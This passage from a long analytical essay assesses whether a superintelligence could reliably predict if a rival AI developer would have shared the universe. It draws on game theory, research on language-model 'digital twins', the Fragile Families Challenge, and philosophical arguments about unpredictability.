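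Alice could restore the earlier thresholds by having her superintelligence hold a lottery. If it judged Bob 70% likely to share, it would give him a 70% chance of getting the full half of the universe and a 30% chance of getting nothing. The lottery would be harder on honest developers whom the superintelligence underestimated, but it would also make being a suspected cheat less attractive. Which rule works better depends on the errors the superintelligence is likely to make.

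### When the rival may not comply either

The calculations so far assume that Alice complies. Bob can't be sure of that, and if he is generous, he may share with a rival who would have given him nothing.

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) worked out how accurately people have to read one another in this kind of situation. He was answering the Foole, a character in Hobbes who grants that it can be rational to make an agreement but asks why it should be rational to keep it. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" always does what is best for himself. A "constrained maximizer" gives up some of her own advantage to reach a fair outcome with others who will do the same. Gauthier concludes that constrained maximizers do better if there are enough of them, they can identify one another, and they can avoid mistaking straightforward maximizers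 for their own kind.

Predicting whether someone would keep a commitment would be easy if people were transparent. Murray, in a thesis on whether morality can rest on agreements between self-interested people, explains that Gauthier makes the weaker assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

For translucent people, Gauthier measures payoffs on a scale from 0, for someone who cooperates and gets cheated, to 1, for someone who cheats a cooperator. The other symbols are:

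- u′ is the payoff when nobody cooperates.
- u″ is the payoff when both sides cooperate.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who then cheats her.
- r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

A constrained maximiser can expect u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′. She gains when she cooperates with someone like herself, and she loses when a cheat takes advantage of her. A straightforward maximiser can expect u′ + rq(1 − u′), because he gains only when he meets a constrained maximiser who misreads him. The first figure is larger when

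p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares the temptation to cheat with the benefit of cooperating. The second term accounts for the damage cheaters do and grows as cooperators become rarer.

This condition fits the sharing half of Leake's proposal exactly. Suppose Alice and Bob have both slowed down, each has an even chance of winning, and half the universe is worth 0.707 as much as all of it. If neither would share, Bob expects 0.5. If both would share and recognise each other, he expects 0.707. If Alice would share but he would keep everything, he expects 0.854. If he would share but Alice would keep everything, he expects 0.354. Rescaling these payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 gives u′ = 0.293 when neither would share and u″ = 0.707 when both would. The hit rate h replaces p, and the false-alarm rate f replaces q.

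If half of all rivals would share, then r is 0.5, and the right-hand side is 1.71 + 0.71, or about 2.4. The superintelligence has to be at least 2.4 times as likely to approve a sharer as a faker. A judge with 80% accuracy approves sharers four times as often as fakers, so it meets this requirement. If every rival would share, the second term is zero and the required ratio falls to 1.71, the same as in the earlier calculation for fakers.

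If only one rival in ten would share, however, the ratio has to exceed 8. The judge then needs to be about 89% accurate, so 80% is no longer enough. Most of the losers it judges are fakers, and each time it approves one by mistake, the winner gives half the universe to someone who would not have shared. As r approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit. The first few developers to become sharers therefore need a much better judge than those who join after sharing has become common.

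Murray tests an accuracy of 80% in an imaginary tournament of twenty players, and admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Players score 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for cooperating with a cheat. When everyone is transparent, players who cooperate with other cooperators score 54, while cheats score 42. With 80% accuracy, the cooperators' score drops to 51.6 and the cheats still get 42. Murray's formula is rough, and these totals don't yet allow for how common each type of player is when someone makes a mistake, but here, as in the calculations for Bob, misreading reduces the advantage of cooperating long before it removes it.

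The tournament also includes "reciprocal cooperators", a type Murray takes from the philosopher Peter Danielson. They cooperate only with players whose cooperation depends on theirs, and they cheat anyone who would cooperate regardless. They score highest when everyone is transparent, with 56 points, but at 80% accuracy they score 51.2, slightly less than ordinary cooperators. They have to make a finer distinction than the other players, so they can misjudge others in more ways.

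A superintelligence might want to make the same distinction. Under Leake's shortest instruction, to maximise the winner's values "as per LDT", it may see no reason to reward a Bob who would have shared with anybody, since he would have shared with Alice whatever she did. It would then have to predict both whether Bob would have shared and why. The thresholds calculated here apply only to predicting whether he would have shared, which is easier.

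*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which presumably happens when one cooperator mistakes another for a cheat and takes advantage of her. The calculations for Bob already include a similar case, in which he keeps the whole universe because his superintelligence wrongly rejects an honest Alice.

Franssen's deeper objection is that Gauthier's argument arguably works only for a single person who joins a population that follows simple rules rather than choosing rationally. That person can treat r as fixed, but if everybody chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on all their choices. The calculations for Bob have the same weakness, since they fix how likely Alice is to comply and then work out his best response, while Alice is trying to work out hers.

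## Measuring how well AI systems predict individual people today

Nobody can test a superintelligence on Bob, but researchers have tested how well today's language models predict particular people. Given enough information about someone, the models predict fairly well what that person will say about politics or religion. They are much worse at predicting who will cooperate when cooperating costs money, which is closer to what Alice needs to know.

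### Building a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one real person to predict that person's answers. Most twins need no special training. Researchers put the data in the model's prompt, tell the model to answer as the person would, and ask it a question the person has already answered. They then compare the model's answer with the person's, which the model hasn't seen.

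In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used interviews to build AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and then about family, work, health, money and politics. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. People don't always give the same answer twice, so a fair standard for a twin is how closely the person's own retest matches their first answers.

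Other researchers use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers, about 128,000 characters per person. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The team, mostly at Columbia University, preregistered the studies, publishing their plans in advance.

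### Predicting the average and telling people apart

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate their trust in strangers at 4 out of 10 on average, and Bob rates his at 7. A model that predicts 4 for everybody is off by only three points for Bob, but its prediction contains no information about him. Shuffling its predictions among the participants would leave each person's prediction at 4.

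Leake's procedure depends on the deviations, because a judge that knew only the average would give honest and dishonest rivals the same estimate.

To measure whether a model can tell people apart, researchers usually take one question and correlate the model's predictions with the real answers across people. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between people perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all.

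A model can improve on this measure without making smaller errors. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A twin that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a twin with more data might predict 3 and 5. Both twins are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly predicts the two-point difference between the people. It overestimates both ratings by the same amount, and a constant bias like this would leave Bob's incentive largely intact.

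### Survey answers

Park and colleagues' best-known result comes from their first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the twins replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own answers two weeks later. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview.

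| Method of prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins are now 92% as accurate as the retest, but giving everyone the most common answer is already 75% as accurate. A fairer comparison is how much each improves on that baseline. The retest beats it by about 20 percentage points and the best twins beat it by 13.5, about two-thirds as much, so the twins have clearly learned something about individuals.

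Peng and colleagues' results are much weaker. Their accuracy score is 1 for an exact prediction and 0 for an error spanning the whole scale, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
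| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money to demographics improved accuracy by only 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was still low at 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

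The 85% and the 0.20 are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. Much of the 85% comes from knowing what people in general tend to say, which contributes nothing to a correlation across people. Ahn and colleagues show this with Twin-2K-500, whose twins had also scored well on the first kind of measure. In their reconstruction of the original test, the twins are 89.0% as accurate as people's own retest, while predicting the average answer for everybody is 92.6% as accurate as the retest. Predicting the average was also more accurate than the twins in the three other datasets they examined.

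The choice of questions also affects how well digital twins do. Park and colleagues' twins do well even when they are scored on distinguishing one person from another. When the twins are built from both interviews and surveys, their answers to questions with ordered options have a correlation of about 0.64 with people's actual answers, compared with 0.76 when the same people are retested. The General Social Survey covers topics that also come up in the interviews, such as politics and religion, while many of the Columbia studies put people in new situations that had little to do with their earlier answers.

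Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins captured question-specific differences accounting for 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 other questions they captured only 0.4%, although people's stable opinions differed nearly as much. A twin can apparently tell people apart when its data include something close to the question. Bob's records won't include anything very close to giving away half the universe, even if they include a great deal about his politics.

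### Choices that cost money

Three of Park and colleagues' games resemble parts of Leake's proposal.

In the dictator game, a player divides $5 between herself and a stranger who has no say. Her position is roughly that of a developer who has won. In the trust game, one player sends some of her $3 to another, the experimenters triple it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, the receiver already has the benefit when she decides whether to pay for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $8 and the other player gets $2.

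| Correlation across people | Twin with the interview | Twin with the interview and surveys | Own choice two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: amount given | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Trust game: share returned | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated or not | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of people cooperated, and the interview-based twins predicted that 75% would. Because the game has only two choices, these figures and the correlation of 0.08 imply that the twins predicted cooperation for about 78% of the people who cooperated and about 70% of those who defected. The twins were therefore correct for about 60% of people, whereas predicting that everybody would cooperate would have been correct for 64%.

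A judge like this would be useless to Alice. In the example where Bob values a share of the universe at its square root, her superintelligence has to approve honest developers at least 1.71 times as often as fakers, but the twins' ratio is about 1.1.

Some of the gap arises because the people themselves were not very consistent. If as many people cooperated the second time as the first, using each person's first choice to predict the second would give a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 44%. The ratio of the two is 1.7, just short of the requirement. Bob might be more consistent about a commitment he had considered for years than people are about a game worth a few dollars. The game is also only a rough stand-in for compliance, because it involves no promise and a player may defect because she expects the other to defect.

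The interviews seem to have contained very little evidence of how people would play the games. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 look for such evidence, and for answers to the survey questions, in 200 people's transcripts. On average, people had stated or implied their answers to 41% of the survey questions, but the transcripts gave a basis for inferring their choice in the prisoner's dilemma in only 1% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The same could be true of a developer's interviews and blog posts.

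### Hyper-rationality

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which twins distort human behaviour. "Hyper-rationality", in which twins are better informed and more rational than the people they represent, matters most for a promise that requires sacrifice. Their twins tended to know the correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and were more likely to choose online content to influence later recommendations. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a related finding that models can't imitate people who perform worse than the models do.

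A hyper-rational twin may predict that Bob would keep everything once he had won, even if the real Bob would share out of pride or guilt, or because he had told his children he would. Such a prediction would underestimate how trustworthy honest developers are, and if twins predicted the same of nearly everyone, they would barely distinguish honest developers from dishonest ones. The mega-study gives some reason to worry about this, since the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

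The forecast also depends on which theory of rationality is built into the model. A twin that assumes Bob follows logical decision theory perfectly would predict that he would share, and would overestimate how likely he is to share if he doesn't follow that theory perfectly.

In Park and colleagues' games, twins given interview and survey data put 56% of their money into a shared pot, while the real participants put in 74%. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the twins cooperated 70% of the time, slightly more than people did, and a model with no personal data cooperated every time. Peng and colleagues also found signs that twins give more socially desirable answers than people do, and that their answers correlate less with people's when social desirability is salient.

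Sharing the universe after winning it would mean giving up a great deal, and it would also be very admirable. Assuming that people are hyper-rational would lower the forecast that a developer would share, while social desirability bias would raise it, so nobody can correct the forecast just by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Whether newer models and more data help

Newer models have not always predicted individuals better. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy of their best twins on surveys rose from 68.3% to 72.8%, but the accuracy of their interview-based twins on the prisoner's dilemma fell from 64% to 60%. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their highest correlation was 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1.

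Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether digital twins could replace some of the people in an experiment. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins can reproduce an experiment's average effect while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Most of these studies had no obvious connection to the personal data, so they added a directly related one on how Americans think the opposing party sees them. Newer models and richer data improved some aspects of performance but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers would need.

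Wang and colleagues also point out that researchers can use human answers to correct a twin's average error, but not to add information about individuals that its predictions lack. For Alice, this means that recalibration can fairly easily correct a biased judge but can't improve an uninformative one.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with inferring personality from what people write. Most models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

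Models trained on human behaviour are more promising. The best known is Centaur, a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Centaur predicts the behaviour of people who weren't in its training data and generalises to new tasks. The paper also describes results from a newer benchmark, Psych-201, which suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes models less like people. If so, the twins may be weak partly because companies train models to be helpful, and other training could undo this. On the same benchmark, though, giving an ordinary chat model a persona didn't improve its predictions of individuals. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, they performed worse than twins built on GPT, possibly because Centaur is based on a weaker model or because the new studies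 were too unlike its training data.

Training a model on other people's answers to the questions it will predict also has mixed results. Park and colleagues did this with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and reached 75.2% on the survey, the highest of any of their methods. Its average error on the money games was also lower than that of the ordinary twins, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Ahn and colleagues examined another model, which its developers had trained on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it hadn't seen.

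The most encouraging evidence for Alice may come from records of people's behaviour. Park and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a model with a log of someone's everyday computer use can predict their later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Alice's superintelligence might have decades of Bob's emails, purchases and decisions, a much better source than a two-hour interview.

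### What follows for a superintelligence

These results measure how particular models perform with particular data, so they don't establish the limit of what a superintelligence could do. There is good evidence that those models miss things they could have found. In Twin-2K-500, people answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation between people was stable over that time. The digital twins explained about 5% of the variation, so most of what they missed was lasting differences between people rather than random noise.

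The twins' own data contained some of the missing information. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same personal records, and it explained about 15% of the variation. A superintelligence should be able to explain at least that much from the same data.

But the results weaken Leake's inference from general intelligence to skill at this task. Claude Opus 5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, yet it was worse at predicting who would cooperate. The gap between either model and a superintelligence is vastly larger than the gap between the two, so this is weak evidence about how well a superintelligence would predict people. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an AI that excels at mathematics or programming must also be good at judging Bob.

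The regression was also trained on other people's answers to each question, which let it learn how personal records relate to those answers. No such answers exist for sharing the universe, so Alice's superintelligence would have to use other kinds of behaviour to infer how someone like Bob would choose.

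## Separating errors that intelligence can remove from those it cannot

If Alice's superintelligence misjudges Bob because it reasons badly from the evidence, a more intelligent one would do better. More intelligence helps much less if the evidence is missing, and not at all if nothing determined what Bob would do. An attempt to predict the lives of American teenagers gives some idea of how much error can remain after many capable people have tried to remove it.

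### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest in which 160 teams of researchers predicted the same six outcomes from the same data. The data covered 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000, and included 12,942 variables for each family. These were collected between the child's birth and age nine through tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. The teams were also given the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes were the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver entered job training.

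Predicting the average for everybody scored 0, and perfect predictions scored 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 on grades and hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did only slightly worse. Less detailed data can give even weaker results. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several algorithms scored 0.013 when using mostly basic social facts to predict how long individuals lived.

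The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. All the methods tended to fail on the same families. Garip (2020) takes this as a hint that the surveys missed something essential about those families, so the errors may be due as much to the data as to the methods. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he doubted a "magical 13,001st variable" would have made a huge difference. He was less sure about the effect of having data on a million times more families.

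This is decent evidence that better methods alone wouldn't have helped much with those data, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a superintelligence could predict. All 160 teams learned from the same two thousand or so examples, while a superintelligence would also draw on other sources for far more knowledge of people.

### What the interviews found

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) used follow-up interviews with the families to find out what the predictions had missed. The researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, deliberately including many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

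They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Better reasoning can reduce only learning error. New data can reduce irreducible error, despite its name, by separating people who used to look identical.

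The interviews turned up several reasons why such people end up differently. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicted an average grade of 3.04 for Lola, who got 3.75. The surveys hadn't captured that an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they physically fought and her mother sometimes called the police.

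Better surveys could have picked up both of these facts by the time the children were nine, but not what happened to Bella and Charles. Bella's father died unexpectedly some years later. Charles, who got 1.75 instead of 3.15, went to an online school, and in the term that counted he attended from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to this.

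If Bob had won, events like the bereavements and basements would have happened along the way too. Researchers could ask Bella later what had gone wrong, but they can't ask anyone how Bob's victory came about, because he never won.

More data about Bob wouldn't necessarily improve the forecast. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and every pairing of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, but the contest supplied only 2,121 children with known grades. Adding people reduces learning error, while adding facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there are more patterns to learn from the same number of cases. Alice's superintelligence could have this problem if it has millions of facts about one man.

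### Dividing the error about Bob

Suppose Bob's true chance of complying is 0.6. The best yes-or-no verdict is "yes", which is wrong 40% of the time however intelligent the judge is, whereas a forecast of 0.6 is exactly right. *As good as it gets?* cites a definition under which an outcome is predictable only if forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities and the true distribution isn't too broad. Bob's compliance arguably fails the second condition, but Leake's procedure needs only the first, because it scales Bob's share to the probability.

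The yes-or-no verdict also gives Bob less reason to improve. He gets a "yes" at 0.6 and would get the same "yes" at 0.95.

Now suppose instead that the 0.6 is only an average. Bob's records fit two types of developer equally well, and the types are equally common: steadfast developers, who would comply with probability 0.95, and waverers, who would comply with probability 0.25. A judge who reasoned perfectly from these records would forecast 0.6, but an overly trusting judge forecasts 0.8. If we count compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0, and square the difference between forecast and outcome, the trusting judge's average error is 0.28, which divides as follows.

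| Source of the error | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 0.8 when the records support 0.6 | 0.04 | Better reasoning |
| Not knowing which sort of developer Bob is | 0.1225 | More data |
| The chance that remains in each developer | 0.1175 | Nothing |

Bob's incentive is weakened mainly by the judge's uncertainty about which type of developer he is. The constant bias of 20 points weakens it only slightly. The chance that remains once the judge knows Bob's type does not weaken it at all, because the judge would then estimate 0.95 or 0.25, and Bob's share would follow his real reliability.

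So the proposal depends mostly on whether a superintelligence can find evidence that separates steadfast developers from waverers. Greater intelligence may help with that too, because a superintelligence can notice differences in the records that people would miss and think of new places to look.

### Records, questions and brain scans

The superintelligence has to predict Bob as he was during the race, and his emails, contracts and accounts have the advantage of showing how he behaved at the time. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that people may be more predictable when an earlier instance of the same outcome is available. Bob has never shared a universe, but he may once have paid a former partner who had no legal claim and nothing left to offer him. Using this evidence assumes that such occasions arose and left traces, that Bob didn't stage them for a future judge, and that a man who acts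 honourably when a million dollars is at stake would still do so with a galaxy at stake.

If Bob is still alive, the superintelligence can also question him. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews show that two hours of conversation may reveal a neighbour whom thousands of survey variables missed. Bob's own statement that he would have shared is weak evidence, but he and the people around him could explain why he kept one promise and broke another, if they remember accurately and are willing to talk. It is also easier to find a cause for known bad grades than to work out what the same facts would have led to. Bob's case is harder because there is no outcome to explain, and even with known grades, Lundberg and colleagues say only that the events they heard about *may* have caused the unexpected ones.

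Measuring Bob's brain might reveal dispositions that he doesn't know he has, but early results were modest. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes an experiment in which brain scans predicted which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds in advance, with about 60% accuracy. Aaronson had once written a crude program that regularly predicted people's next key press with about 70% accuracy, using only patterns in their earlier presses. A superintelligence would presumably have much better instruments, but it would still need a theory connecting its measurements to what Bob would do with unlimited power, and a way of measuring him that didn't change him.

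The scan would also capture Bob after he had lost, perhaps years after he slowed down, and losing may have made him humbler or more bitter than he was during the race. If scanning technology arrived early enough, he could avoid this problem by having a scan made during the race and leaving it for whoever won.

### Simulating Bob

With a detailed enough scan, the superintelligence could simulate Bob in many possible victories and use the proportion in which he shared to estimate the chance that he would share. If the true proportion were 60%, an estimate from about 370 runs would be within five percentage points of it 95% of the time.

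This method assumes much more than the others, because the superintelligence has to model Bob, the world he would have won, and the AI he would have consulted about his promise. A complete copy of Bob seems unnecessary, though this is disputable. Aaronson argues that reliably predicting someone's choice in Newcomb's problem requires a complete copy of that person, because people can base the choice on anything they like, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. But few people would decide the fate of the universe that way, and a forecast of 0.6 can allow for those who might.

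The more faithful the simulation, the more likely it is to be a person. As Aaronson points out, no test seems able to distinguish a perfect predictor of someone from a second copy of them. If simulated Bobs are conscious, 370 of them would each believe they had won everything, and the superintelligence would then have to switch them off or keep them running.

Aaronson proposes that, whether or not emulated brains are conscious, it is wrong to irreversibly destroy something irreplaceable. Deleting the last copy of a mind would then be like murder, while deleting one of several copies would be at worst like damaging property. But the simulated Bobs would not be exact copies of one another, because each would have lived through a different victory, so deleting any of them could still destroy something irreplaceable. The rule also doesn't address what they might suffer before anyone deletes them.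 An aligned superintelligence might well refuse to run such simulations. It would then have to use a cruder model, and this ethical constraint would limit its accuracy before it reached the limits of its intelligence.

Simulation also affects how a developer who knows about it should behave. Aaronson favours taking only box B in Newcomb's problem because the person choosing might be the predictor's simulation, in which case the choice helps determine what the predictor puts in the box. Similarly, if Bob appeared to win, he couldn't be sure whether he had really won or whether Alice had won and her superintelligence was testing him in a simulation.

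Suppose it runs one simulation and gives the real Bob half the universe if the simulated Bob shares, and nothing otherwise. If Bob's utility is the square root of his share of the universe, sharing lowers his utility by 0.293 if his victory is real and raises the real Bob's utility by 0.707 if it is simulated. A purely causal reasoner who cares about the world outside the simulation should therefore share if he thinks the chance that he is simulated is above about 29%. If he and Alice were equally likely to win, he might reasonably estimate that chance at 50%.

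With hundreds of simulations, each simulated Bob has less influence on the verdict, and it isn't clear what probability Bob should give to being one of them. Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an experimenter tosses a coin while you are unconscious, makes a thousand copies of you if it lands heads, and wakes everyone in identical rooms. Some people say the chance of heads is still 50% when you wake up, while others say heads is now a thousand times as likely as tails.

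If a simulated Bob could tell that he was in a simulation, he would behave well to pass the test, and the superintelligence would overestimate how trustworthy he is. If he couldn't tell, the test would stay accurate, because a Bob who had really won would have the same doubts about whether he was in a simulation and would act on them in the same way. But the real Bob could spend a thousand years looking for signs of a simulation before he decided what to do, so the simulation would have to stay convincing for that long.

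### Arguments that nobody could predict him

Some writers have argued that no amount of intelligence could overcome certain limits on prediction. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person whose strongest wish is to act contrary to a psychologist's prediction. She has all the psychologist's information and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. If it implies that she will turn left, she turns right. So the information can't imply a correct prediction, even if every event has a cause. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she can calculate it herself.

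In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson answer this argument by pointing out that the psychologist must work through the woman's calculations to predict her, while she must work through the psychologist's to defy the prediction. With enough computing power, either could finish against a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. Scriven's argument needs both to finish, and if only the psychologist does, the prediction stands.

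Bob doesn't meet Scriven's conditions anyway. During the race, he can't reproduce the reasoning of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. If he had won, his own superintelligence might have worked out what Alice's would have predicted, but he would also have had to care more about proving that prediction wrong than about what happened to the universe. Someone who only wants the universe for himself is easy to predict. Scriven also recommends choosing at random, ideally with a quantum device. If Bob planned to toss a quantum coin, nobody could foresee his choice, but a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right.

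*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits on prediction from the fact that any predicting device is part of the universe it predicts. These limits hold under any laws of physics, even without chaos or quantum randomness. For example, a device asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no" is wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no". Such results rule out a machine that can predict everything, but whether Bob would have shared isn't a question about the machine's output, and the output can't affect him because he never sees it. The paper also proves that no universe can contain two "strong" inference devices, Wolpert's counterpart of universal computers. That could matter if two superintelligences tried to predict each other, but it doesn't prevent one from predicting a human.

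Physics might make Bob unpredictable regardless of what he sees. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, and a brain may amplify a single photon's effect on one neuron into a different decision. Aaronson doesn't think chaos or quantum randomness is enough to make people unpredictable in a deep sense. Chaos alone is a practical problem of measurement. Quantum randomness has exact probabilities, so physicists can calculate how likely a radioactive atom is to decay within an hour, even though they can't predict when it will decay. If chaos and quantum randomness are the only obstacles, the superintelligence can still arrive at a probability of 0.6.

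Aaronson's own suggestion, about which he remains sceptical, would be more of an obstacle. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring it generally disturbs it. Some such states might have survived from the early universe without leaving any trace from which a predictor could learn even their probabilities. If brains amplify these states, some human choices have no probability that anyone could discover, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Brains might be subject to this even though the weather probably isn't, because a single neuron on the edge of firing could alter a person's life, while one more butterfly would hardly change the probability of a storm in Shanghai next year.

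Nobody knows whether such states exist, or whether their effects would take seconds or days to influence a decision. If they do affect people like Bob, the superintelligence might be able to say only that his chance of sharing was between 0.5 and 0.7, even if he never sees the prediction. He would still have a reason to comply as long as the range moved up when he became more trustworthy.

Aaronson also imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks people will choose but regularly fails to predict their most momentous decisions. A superintelligence might have the same weakness simply because it would have seen Bob choose thousands of dinners but make few momentous decisions.

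### No past winners

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could learn from children whose grades they knew. But nobody has won a race to superintelligence, so no examples show how a developer's earlier life relates to what he did after winning. Once Alice wins, she will be the only example, and she is a poor guide to Bob because she is already carrying out the procedure.

Lundberg and colleagues say that researchers who lack cases have to rely on expert knowledge, and they see no evidence that anyone has enough of it to predict how lives will go. A superintelligence might develop a much better psychology. It could also study founders who gave up control of their companies, or generals who seized power and then held elections. But *As good as it gets?* quotes a stricter view of prediction, which requires a result to have "recurred consistently under a known range of different conditions".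 A prediction that a developer would share the universe can't meet that standard, because no one has ever done so.

Scriven notes that anyone who uses an instrument without understanding how it works needs a trial period to establish that it is reliable. An instrument that always points one place too far along the dial is usable once a trial has revealed the error. The superintelligence can run a partial trial by taking Bob's records up to ten years ago, or a simulation based on them, predicting what he did next, and comparing the prediction with what happened. It can do the same for thousands of other people, including some who suddenly became rich or powerful. The trial would show whether its estimates distinguish between people who keep promises that require sacrifice and people who break them, and success would be a good reason to trust its judgment of character. But none of these people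 would have controlled an aligned superintelligence with nobody left to answer to.

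## Weighing a stated commitment as evidence

Alice's superintelligence has no past winners to learn from, but Bob may have promised in writing to share if he won. That promise is evidence that he would share only if people who would keep such a promise make it more often than people who would break it. The two groups can end up making the same promise in at least three ways, and Leake's claim that nobody can fool a superintelligence addresses only one of them.

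### Three kinds of false pledge

Suppose that Bob pledged to share and would in fact have kept everything.

He may have been lying. If so, the difference between what he believed and what he said probably left traces, perhaps in a message to a colleague or in the questions he asked his lawyers. Leake's claim is most believable in this case, because a superintelligence that could read decades of his records would be very good at finding those traces.

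He may also have been sincere but mistaken about himself, in which case even a perfect lie detector would pass him.

Or Bob may have left too little evidence for anyone to tell whether he meant his pledge. Perhaps he pledged in a single sentence, preferred the telephone to email, and ran a company that deleted its messages after thirty days. He could then get away with a false pledge without outwitting a superintelligence, as long as the surviving records looked like an honest person's. The superintelligence could hold the gaps against him, but it would then also penalise honest companies that delete old messages.

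Another commenter on Leake's post complained that it dismisses deception in a line or two, although people who reach the top of a leading AI company have probably had a lot of practice at it. Skill at deceiving people face to face would be of little use against a superintelligence, but knowing what not to put in writing might help more.

As a rough calculation, suppose Alice has a perfect lie detector and 100 developers have all pledged to share. Fifty would share, 20 are lying, and 30 sincerely expect to share but wouldn't. If Alice rejects only the liars, she approves all of the sharers and 60% of those who would renege, so she approves sharers about 1.7 times as often as renegers. By the earlier calculation, when half of all rivals would share, a judge has to approve sharers about 2.4 times as often as renegers before a developer is better off being a sharer. Alice would reach that ratio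 only if no more than about 20 of the fifty renegers were sincere.

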